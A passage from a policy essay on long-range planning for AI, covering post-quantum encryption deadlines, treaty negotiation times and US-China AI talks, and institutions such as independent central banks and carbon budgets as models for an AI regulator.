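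Some of the uncertainty comes from double counting, because a developer may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. In 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The order improved the forecast by making exaggerated requests expensive, and it moved some of the risk of a wrong forecast from households to data centres. Because a gas plant may run for 40 years, households still carry the risk after the data centres' commitments end.

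### Replacing the world's encryption

Encryption planners knew early that a quantum computer might break their systems, and they set dates to replace them. The public-key encryption that protects bank payments and web traffic relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one that large, but in 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, began a competition to find replacements, known as *post-quantum cryptography*. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

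The replacement plans run into the 2030s. In November 2024, NIST proposed discouraging the most common strength of the old methods after 2030 and forbidding the old methods altogether after 2035. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to identify by 2028 everything that needs changing, finish the most important changes by 2031 and finish the rest by 2035. These dates are reasonable given how long an earlier replacement has taken. Chinese researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for checking that a file is genuine, was weaker than its designers intended, and NIST doesn't expect to retire it fully until the end of 2030.

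Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a test for whether such a plan is late. Let M be the years needed to migrate, S the years for which the data must stay secret, and T the years until somebody can break the old encryption. The plan is late if M + S > T. S matters because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a machine can break the encryption. If migration takes the nine years left until 2035 and medical records should stay private for twenty years after that, the plan is in time only if no such machine exists before 2055.

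Finishing in 2031 would bring that date forward to 2051. It would not protect records that somebody has already copied, which become readable whenever the machine arrives. Finishing sooner would expose fewer new records in this way, so it would most help organisations that send a lot of long-lived secrets.

The official dates assume that the old encryption will hold until the 2030s and that the new encryption will hold for decades. In late November 2026 researchers cast doubt on both assumptions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results found by one of its internal models about lattices, the grid-like structures whose mathematics underlies two of NIST's three standards. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems that is far faster than anyone had thought possible. The Cryptography Incident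 Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). Given both warnings, organisations must leave the old methods sooner while trusting the new ones slightly less.

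Cryptographers had partly prepared for this. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of NIST's scrutiny, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST's third standard does not use lattices, and the backup it chose in 2025 for the main encryption standard relies on different mathematics. Web browsers such as Chrome already combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. These precautions don't require forecasting which method will fail or what will break it.

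### When a plan can leave AI out

Leaving AI out of a long plan is reasonable if including it would not change the planner's decision. Suppose a town that needs parking can either build a car park for $40 million that lasts 40 years, or rent land for $1.5 million a year and stop at any time. If people still need the parking for all 40 years, renting costs $60 million and building is cheaper. If self-driving taxis end the need for parking after ten years, renting costs only $15 million.

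The two choices cost the same on average if the chance of the taxis is about 44%. A planner who puts the chance at 10% or 30% should build, and can leave self-driving cars out of the plan without harm. One who puts it at 60% should rent. The town only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 44%, not forecast it precisely. But it needs to do the calculation once, and most of the planning bodies in Guerra's study had not done so for self-driving cars.

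The threshold also depends on how easily the town can reverse its decision. If it could sell the car park after ten years for $25 million, building would cost a net $15 million, the same as renting, and the town should build regardless of what it thought about taxis.

By this test, the Social Security trustees can reasonably leave most of AI's effects out of their estimate of the gap. They revise the estimate every year, the reserves run out in 2032, and even a large rise in productivity would not close the gap by then. The LEAP experts' figures imply only about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. Congress has to address the shortfall whichever forecast is right.

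Congress has less reason to ignore AI when it chooses which tax to raise. Raising the payroll tax is the obvious remedy, but it would make pensions depend even more on wages. If AI moved 5% of wages into profits, the payroll tax would raise 5% less, while a single-rate tax on all income would raise about as much as before. Congress last rebuilt Social Security's finances in 1983, so the choice could last for forty years. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director who helped model AI's effect on the debt, told the news service The Center Square in July that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI will do to taxes and spending.

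## How long do international agreements take?

Congress can change a payroll tax on its own, but it can't slow down a Chinese AI company. People who want both countries to hold back together, as in Plan A, need an international agreement, and its response time has five stages:

1. *Preparation*. Scientists and officials work on definitions, drafts and ways to check compliance, often before anyone has agreed to talk.
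2. *Negotiation*. Delegates hold formal talks until they adopt a text.
3. *Signature*. Governments announce that they mean to join, and must not undermine the treaty in the meantime.
4. *Ratification*. Each state approves the treaty at home, which makes it binding on that state.
5. *Entry into force*. The treaty takes effect once enough states, or certain named ones, have ratified it.

| Agreement | First warning or proposal | Formal talks begin | Signature | Entry into force | Talks to signature |
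|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | Nearly 5 years |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1957 | Mid-1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 7 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1960s | 1984 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 9 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1974 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months |
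| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Early 2000s | February 2007 | December 2008 | August 2010 | Nearly 2 years |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | Mid-2000s | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | About 1 year |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | Spring 2022 | September 2024 | After five ratifications | About 2.5 years |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2020 | February 2022 | After an annex due in May 2027 | After 60 ratifications | Over 5 years |

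The number of countries explains little of the spread. Two dozen signed the Montreal Protocol after nine months of talks, while three countries needed almost five years to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The wait between signature and entry into force also varies, from two months for the test ban to more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Long preparation and short final talks

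The test ban talks stalled over inspections. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments and brought their positions closer, but the Americans still wanted about seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered two or three. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance, without inspections.

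Treaties often take a decade or so of argument and are then finished quickly, according to Bennett's *Evolution of Treaties* (2025). Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts for the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and compiled a database of ten arms control treaties. The interviewees said that successful treaties almost always respond to a disaster or an urgent threat, but that officials had usually spent years, and sometimes decades, on the details beforehand. For example, several governments had scientists working out how to inspect chemical plants long before the Cold War ended, and negotiators finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention less than three years after the Berlin Wall fell.

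The fastest agreements in the table fit this account. New START took a year because an earlier treaty, from 1991, had already given both sides definitions and about fifteen years of practice at inspecting each other. The Montreal Protocol followed a 1985 convention in which governments had agreed to cooperate on the ozone layer, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months after that convention. (The Protocol also lets its members tighten some limits without ratifying them afresh, so the negotiators didn't have to get every number right the first time.)

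The time a treaty takes depends on the event it is measured from. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force nearly thirty years after the first drafts, thirteen years after formal talks began, and less than eight years after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Bennett chose the ten treaties partly because they had worked, so the study can't show that preparation is enough. A proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons also had decades of preparation, but formal negotiations never got going because India and Pakistan each thought the ban would favour the other.

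A disaster doesn't guarantee a quick agreement either. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments started negotiating a pandemic treaty while it was still spreading. According to the WHO, the UN's health agency, its members adopted the main text on 20 May 2025. They left for later an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous germs and what they get in return. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they gave themselves another year, still disagreeing about where to keep the samples and genetic data and when drug makers would owe something for using them. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed the new target of May 2027. If they meet it, governments will be able to start signing the treaty more than seven years after the pandemic began.

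The pandemic negotiators had to divide money, vaccines and data among nearly 200 countries, which is harder than agreeing to stop doing something. An AI agreement that mainly banned a few dangerous activities would be more like the test ban, but if it also promised poorer countries a share of AI's benefits, negotiating it could easily become as difficult as the pandemic talks.

### After the signing

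A treaty can fail to take effect even after countries have signed it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999.

Two teams at Uppsala University looked for patterns in such failures in April 2026, using a database of 128 arms control agreements. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, the first team, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, measured the share of signatories that never ratified, which was about a quarter for both the Arms Trade Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty. They found that the design of an agreement didn't predict this share. It was, if anything, slightly smaller for treaties with more verification, meaning ways to check that members comply. Neither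 procedures for handling disputes nor whether an agreement had two parties or many made a significant difference.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect domestic politics instead. American presidents need two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the longer a treaty waits, the more likely it is that a new government that dislikes it will take office. This explanation comes from case histories and earlier research, not from their test, and they had only two days for the work. The result about design also covers only completed treaties. Bennett's interviewees thought that demands for verification make it harder to agree on a text, so strict treaties may fail during negotiation and never enter the database.

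*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by the other Uppsala team (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), sorts the agreements by how compliance is checked. Under some, an independent body can inspect, while under others states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% have no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

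This record is discouraging for Plan A, in which the United States and China would inspect each other's AI work closely. Wan and colleagues think verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett's interviewees mostly disagreed. They said that trust helps, but that rivals sign arms treaties because doing so serves their interests, and that trust grows once a treaty works. New START supports their view, since the talks began less than a year after Russia's war with Georgia.

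Bennett cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that governments struggle most to control technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Inspectors would have to see so much that the host country would give away secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention covers such a technology, and it has no inspections. AI poses the same difficulty, although a data centre that draws as much power as a city is easier to find than a laboratory growing germs.

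### Leaving the great powers out

A group of governments can also go ahead without the countries that are blocking an agreement. By 2006, talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that may explode years later, had stalled in a UN forum where any state could veto. In February 2007 Norway invited willing governments to Oslo and started again. Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the UN talks:

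- Governments had to commit to the goal before the negotiations began.
- They set a two-year deadline.
- They allowed voting, so no single state could block the text.
- They invited campaign groups to take part.

States began work on a ban on cluster munitions in Oslo in February 2007 and adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later. So far 111 states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, left the treaty in March 2025.

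Wan and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons because, they argue, the treaty has made cluster munitions more embarrassing to use. That may be true, and a ban that covers 111 countries has some value even if three powerful ones ignore it, because fewer countries make or store the bombs. The method would work less well for the most advanced AI. Nearly all of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out most of the activity it was meant to control. Bennett similarly concludes that nuclear weapons agreements have had little practical effect when no nuclear power supports them.

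A coalition could still help indirectly by doing the preparation stage for the United States and China. It could agree on common safety tests, or on what counts as a serious incident, and the two countries might later borrow the wording.

### Agreeing before the capability exists

Almost all of the treaties above deal with problems that had already occurred. The usual example of a treaty that came before the problem is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which governments wrote in about seven months. It forbids countries to claim the Moon, where nobody had yet landed, or to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

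The second ban was less far-sighted than it sounds. Bennett classes the weapons as already existing, and the United States had exploded a nuclear bomb in space in 1962, damaging several satellites. But no country relied on orbiting bombs. Missiles on the ground did the same job more cheaply, so both superpowers gave up something they hardly wanted. Bennett finds that in arms control generally, governments tend to give up weapons that are of little use compared with the alternatives.

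The ban on claiming the Moon is a better precedent for AI. Neither side knew who would arrive first, so each had reason to limit what the winner could claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument for settling claims to resources in space early. But the 1967 treaty doesn't clearly cover whether a company may own what it mines, probably because nobody at the time expected to mine anything. A follow-up treaty in 1979 tried to deal with this, but no country that launches its own astronauts has joined it. In 2015 Congress declared that American companies could keep what they extracted.

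An early agreement is easier to reach, but it may settle the easy principle and miss the question that later becomes valuable. With AI, even the principle is hard to agree on, because both governments expect advanced AI to be extremely useful. A ban on something neither government wants would be closer to the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is a plausible candidate for such a ban.

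### AI diplomacy in 2026

The only binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a summary of a study by Wade Hoxtell, reports that the negotiations took about two years. To reach agreement, the negotiators, who did not include China, made exceptions for national security and weakened the rules for private companies.

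The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect about three months after it has five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing opened. Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even in force, the treaty would do little about the risks that worry Amodei, because private companies build the models.

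The United Nations has moved more slowly. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* traces its efforts to 2017, when Secretary-General António Guterres first warned the General Assembly about AI. An advisory body followed in 2023 and a mandate from member states in 2024. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in June 2026, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, nine years after Guterres's warning. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

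Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Countries could write a declaration in that time, but a treaty with inspections would have to be negotiated as quickly as New START, which had only two parties and an earlier treaty to build on. Guterres also called in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but on 24 November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

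Smaller groups have agreed on less. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Paris Call shares the Oslo treaty's main weakness, the absence of the most important countries, and lacks the deadline and firm goal that made the Oslo talks work.

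The talks between the United States and China matter most but have produced the least text. Officials from both countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and then dropped the subject. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By September they had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

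The pace then picked up. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that negotiators had discussed AI alongside trade. The talks went ahead even as Trump rejected guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At a summit in Washington that week, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

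Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement.

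By the table's standards, the two countries are still in the preparation stage. But three summits in a year is an unusual amount of attention from their leaders, and Bennett's interviewees thought powerful champions matter a great deal. They largely credited the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles to one determined US secretary of state.

### How long a US-China agreement might take

A forecast published in 2023 considered an agreement between the United States and China to ban training runs likely to produce dangerous AI, with inspections and controls on chips. It started from how long governments had taken to negotiate other agreements:

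| Kind of agreement | Average negotiation | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 years | 20% |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | 3.2 years | 30% |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear agreements | 3.4 years | 10% |
| First agreements on a major class of nuclear weapon | 3.9 years | 20% |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 9.4 years | 20% |

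The weighted average is 4.5 years, or 3.3 years without the inspection agreements in the last row. Those agreements may be a poor comparison, because many of the countries concerned had no plans to build a bomb and no reason to hurry. After an adjustment for frightened leaders working faster than usual, the forecast is about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight.

The table below starts the clock in December 2026 and uses the same two forecasts of AI progress as before.

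| Time to a signed agreement | Late for AGI, LEAP experts | Late for the Automated Coder, Halstead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, as for New START | 2% | 19% |
| 2 years, the forecast's low end | 3% | 39% |
| 4 years, its central estimate | 6% | 64% |
| 8 years, its high end | 12% | 80% |

These figures make diplomacy look quicker and more certain than the forecast implies. The four years start only once both the public and policymakers in the two countries are seriously alarmed about AI, and it isn't obvious that Washington or Beijing has reached that point. The forecast also gave only a 40% chance that serious negotiations would follow the alarm, even if campaigners pushed hard for them. The table leaves out the other 60%, in which serious negotiations don't follow.

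Ratification may matter less than the Uppsala results suggest, because governments sometimes comply without it. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but kept broadly within its limits until 1986. A president can also bypass the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it just as easily, as Trump did in 2018 with the Obama administration's nuclear deal with Iran. An agreement that takes four years would be signed under Trump's successor, so its negotiators have to consider who that might be.

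In Plan A, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029. If they started now, they would have to reach it at least a year faster than the central estimate, and with much more intrusive inspections than in most of the treaties that estimate is based on.

The two governments can shorten the preparation stage without agreeing on anything. Engineers in either country can work on how to count AI chips, or how to check what a data centre is doing without seeing the code. Scientists did similar work on chemical weapons for decades while their governments were enemies. If an AI accident at the end of 2027 makes both governments want a deal, and the technical work is ready so that talks take one year, Halstead's figures give a 39% chance that the Automated Coder arrives before the deal. The chance rises to 68% if the talks take four years because nobody has done the work.

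## Institutions built to look past the next election

Preparation of that kind takes years and wins few votes, so it tends to stop when a new minister wants the money for something else. Voters also doubt that later politicians will keep today's promises, which is one reason governments neglect distant problems. Some governments have dealt with both difficulties by making it harder for themselves and their successors to change course.

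### Why governments can't promise low inflation

In the 1970s, many rich countries' governments promised to bring inflation down and failed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described a general reason for such failures, which economists call *time inconsistency*. The plan that a government is right to announce may not be the one it wants to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983.

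Unexpected inflation helps a government for a while. Workers have agreed to their wages assuming stable prices, so when prices rise, their labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more of it. Suppose the government gains 4 points for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected, and inflation itself subtracts half the square of its rate, so 4% inflation subtracts 8 points.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
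|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 | −16 |
| Government delivers 4% | +8 | −8 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government does better with 4% than with 0%. Workers and firms know this, so they set wages and prices for 4%, and the country's payoff is −8, with higher prices and no extra jobs. The payoff would have been 0 if people had believed the promise of 0% inflation. But they know that even if the government is sincere in January, it can change its mind in June.

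In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker thinks surprise inflation is worth only 1 point instead of 4, inflation settles at 1% and the country scores −0.5. Rogoff warned against going too far, because a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little in a recession.

Most countries now have some form of central bank independence in law. In Britain, since 1997, ministers have set the inflation target (now 2%) and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England has chosen interest rates to meet it. The governor now serves for eight years, longer than a parliament, and has to write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation is more than a percentage point off target.

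### Whether independence lowers inflation

Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*, reviews the evidence and concludes that independence works. As president of Germany's central bank, Nagel has an interest in that conclusion, but treats the doubts fairly. In the early 1990s Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, without slower growth. Adam Posen objected that a country strongly opposed to inflation will probably both create an independent bank and keep prices stable, so the bank's independence may explain little of the stability. In poorer countries, early researchers found no link between inflation and legal independence. They did find that inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often, though presidents may also sack governors because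 inflation is already high.

The longest-run estimates come from *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025), which followed central bank laws and inflation in 134 countries between 1972 and 2023. On its scale of legal independence, which runs from 0 to 1, moving from 0.25 to 0.75 eventually lowers yearly inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in rich countries and 10.2 in poorer ones. The paper found similar results using only the part of each country's independence that could be predicted from its earlier laws, its neighbours' laws and recent loans from the International Monetary Fund. This answers only part of Posen's objection, since neighbours often share an attitude to inflation as well.

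The benefit arrives slowly. Their coefficients for rich countries imply about a third of the effect in the first year, just over half by the second, four fifths by the fifth and nearly all by the tenth. Part of the delay arises because each year's inflation depends on the last, and part is probably the time people need to believe in a reform. A European Central Bank analysis, which measured credibility by how close inflation came to its target, found that the average reform between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility by only 6% after ten years, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026).

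Governments sometimes take back the independence they gave central banks. Athanasopoulos and colleagues count 348 reforms that strengthened it and 95 that weakened it. A president can also undermine it without changing the law, by appointing an obedient governor. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies and found that politically motivated appointments were associated with higher and more volatile inflation.

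Investors help protect central bank independence by making attacks on it financially costly. Nagel describes a study of President Trump's pressure on the US Federal Reserve since 2025. When the pressure increased, share prices and the dollar fell and the price of gold rose. Contrary to the theory, investors' expectations of inflation did not rise.

### Carbon budgets

Climate policy has a similar credibility problem, because anyone deciding whether to build a wind farm has to guess what the next three governments will want. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 tries to settle this in advance by requiring ministers to set a *carbon budget*, a cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions, for every five-year period about twelve years before it starts. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level. Smeeton explains in *Analysis* that the government can choose a different level,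 but both Houses of Parliament have to approve it. The committee also reports on progress every year, and the second part of the Act, *The Committee on Climate Change*, gives ministers until 15 October to respond.

This routine forces politicians to look much further ahead than they otherwise would. In June 2026 Miliband (2026), then the energy secretary, proposed the seventh carbon budget, which would put emissions about 87% below their 1990 level. It covers 2038 to 2042, although the government must face an election by 2029.

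Britain met its first three carbon budgets and is well on track for the fourth, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), and emissions are now half what they were in 1990. The Climate Change Act doesn't account for all of that fall. Emissions were falling before 2008, the recession cut them further, and almost half of the reduction since then came from electricity, where cheaper wind power and a separate tax on carbon helped close the coal plants. The next cuts involve cars and boilers, and they are going less well. The committee found credible plans for only 44% of the reductions Britain needs to meet its 2030 international promise.

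Governments have accepted the committee's long-range limits much more readily than its advice on how to meet them. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined official responses to 592 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020. Ministers accepted 23%, and only 2% in full. They rejected nearly half outright, according to CAST's summary of the research, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025). A limit for 2042 requires little of a minister this year, whereas new rules on heating may lose them votes. On adapting to climate change, ministers were nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated recommendation as a new one.

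Courts have given more force to the budgets than to the advice. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the budgets fell short of the Act's requirements, and ministers had to write new plans.

Cross-party support for the Act has weakened. In 2008 some 465 MPs voted for it and five against, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*, and the Conservative leader at the time had pressed for it. The Conservatives now promise to repeal it. MPs approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), and the House of Lords passed a motion regretting it by 61 to 60. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in August that the commitment to tackling climate change "completely stands" (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham affirms climate commitments*).

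Public approval of the Act's goal of *net zero* by 2050, meaning that Britain adds no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes, fell from 60% in 2019 to 46% in August 2026. Fisher (2026), in *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support*, notes that only 19% disapprove, and that approval fell even though as many people as in 2019 think humans are causing climate change. Experts interviewed for *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) mostly thought the Act had made policy more forward-looking, but they disagreed about whether it could prevent backsliding, and Parliament could repeal it by passing a new Act.

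### Officials who speak for future people

A few countries have given somebody the job of speaking for unborn people, who cannot vote. Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its seventeen members are ordinary MPs. Once in each parliamentary term, the government writes a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee handles almost no bills, so it has little direct effect on law, but it has lasted more than thirty years. It threatens nobody, and MPs who later became ministers have learned about long-term problems by serving on it.

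A 2015 law in Wales requires public bodies to consider future generations and provides for a commissioner who serves for seven years. The commissioner can review a body's work and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. The best-known test was a planned motorway near Newport costing well over £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled it against a planning inspector's advice, citing the cost and the harm to wetlands. It is hard to say how much Howe influenced the decision, since the government was short of money anyway.

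Israel's parliament gave its Commission for Future Generations stronger powers in 2001. The commission could demand information from the government and comment on bills. Members had to allow time for its comments, which in practice let it delay bills, and many came to resent this. When the commissioner's five-year term ended in 2006, they appointed no successor, and they later abolished the post, citing its cost.

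Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, ask authorities to halt environmentally harmful projects and go to court. Viktor Orbán's government then wrote a new constitution, and in 2012 the ombudsman became a deputy to the general ombudsman, with much weaker powers.

### Norway's oil money

Norway worried that oil income would push up wages, ruin other industries and then run out. Since 1996 it has paid its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule that parliament agreed in 2001, governments may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, on average over time. The expected return was 4% a year until 2017 and has been 3% since. Governments can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. They spent more than 4% in several early years and after the financial crisis, then stayed below it for most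 of the 2010s.

Norway's rule of spending about 3 per cent of its oil fund each year is a political agreement, and any parliament could drop it. It has probably lasted because the savings benefit Norwegians every year. With $2 trillion in the fund, the rule allows $60 billion of spending a year, or almost $11,000 per person. Norway also had honest courts and well-funded public services before it had oil. In 1999, as part of a deal with the World Bank, Chad passed a law to save a tenth of its oil royalties for future generations. It scrapped the fund about two years after oil exports began.

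But the income depends on share prices. If the fund lost a third of its value in the "AI correction" its managers have imagined, 3% would be worth $40 billion, and a government used to $60 billion would have to cut spending or spend more than the rule allows.

A country could set up a similar fund to own shares in AI companies. If income moved away from wages, the fund would give the public a claim on profits that a payroll tax would miss. It would also give the government a financial reason to oppose slowing those companies down.

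### Targets and powers

| Institution | Measurable target | Formal power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent central banks | Inflation | Set interest rates | Lower inflation, continuing political pressure |
| UK Climate Change Act | Tonnes of emissions | Binding budgets that courts can enforce | Three budgets met, repeal threatened |
| Norway's fund | 3% of the fund | None beyond parliament's agreement | Mostly kept since 2001 |
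| Finland's committee | None | Replies to a government report | Lasted, little effect on law |
| Welsh commissioner | Dozens of indicators | Recommendations that need an answer | Lasted, some influence |
| Israel's commission | None | Could slow bills | Abolished |
| Hungary's ombudsman | None | Could go to court | Reduced |

Bodies with a measurable target and some formal power have had more effect than bodies that only advise. Power without a target looks precarious, judging by Israel and Hungary. A central bank can point to the inflation rate when a minister complains, but a commissioner for the future who delays a bill can offer only an opinion. Norway's rule suggests that an agreed number can have a large effect even without legal force. Seven cases can't prove any of this, and Posen's objection applies to all of them, since countries that already care about the future are the most likely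 to set up strong institutions to protect it.

### What carries over to AI

Governments face a credibility problem in regulating AI much like the one they face in controlling inflation. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. When a model fails, it may be worth tens of billions of dollars and a Chinese rival may be weeks behind, so the government will be tempted to let it through. Companies that foresee this have less reason to prepare for the test. An independent regulator with the power to block models would make the threat more believable.

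Such a regulator would need a target, and nobody has an equivalent of the inflation rate for AI risk. METR's task lengths measure what AI can do, so an official told to limit them would have to assume that capability itself is the danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Procedural targets are easier to agree on, such as the share of new frontier models that outside testers examine before release, or the number of days before a company reports a serious incident. But they are also easier to meet without making anyone safer, because shallow tests would count too. Rogoff's warning also applies, since a regulator who cared only about safety would block too many useful systems. Voters could also reasonably object that elected politicians should decide how much risk to accept.

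If a new AI regulator opened today and gained credibility as gradually as central bank independence lowers inflation in rich countries, it would have a little over half of its eventual effect by the end of 2028 and four fifths by the end of 2031. On Halstead's figures, the Automated Coder will probably arrive before the end of 2031, though the LEAP experts think AGI is unlikely by then. Economists can't offer much advice on building credibility faster. *"Rules Rather Than Discretion" After Twenty Five Years*, a review of the work that followed Kydland and Prescott, notes that this work contains very little about how central bankers first establish their reputations. A regulator that can order a model off the market needs less of a reputation, though it still needs ministers who won't overrule it.

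The closest existing bodies are the AI security institutes, government teams that test advanced models. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until 2025. By then it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, enough for substantial testing. But it began with no legal basis, no numerical target and no right of access to models, so it relied on companies agreeing to let it test them. Ministers can change its name, budget or purpose at will. The Labour government promised in 2024 to give it a legal basis but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The American institute, founded at about the same time inside the standards agency NIST, also relied on voluntary agreements. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome" regulation by other countries.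 The EU's AI Office has real powers, but it is part of the European Commission and lacks a central bank's independence.

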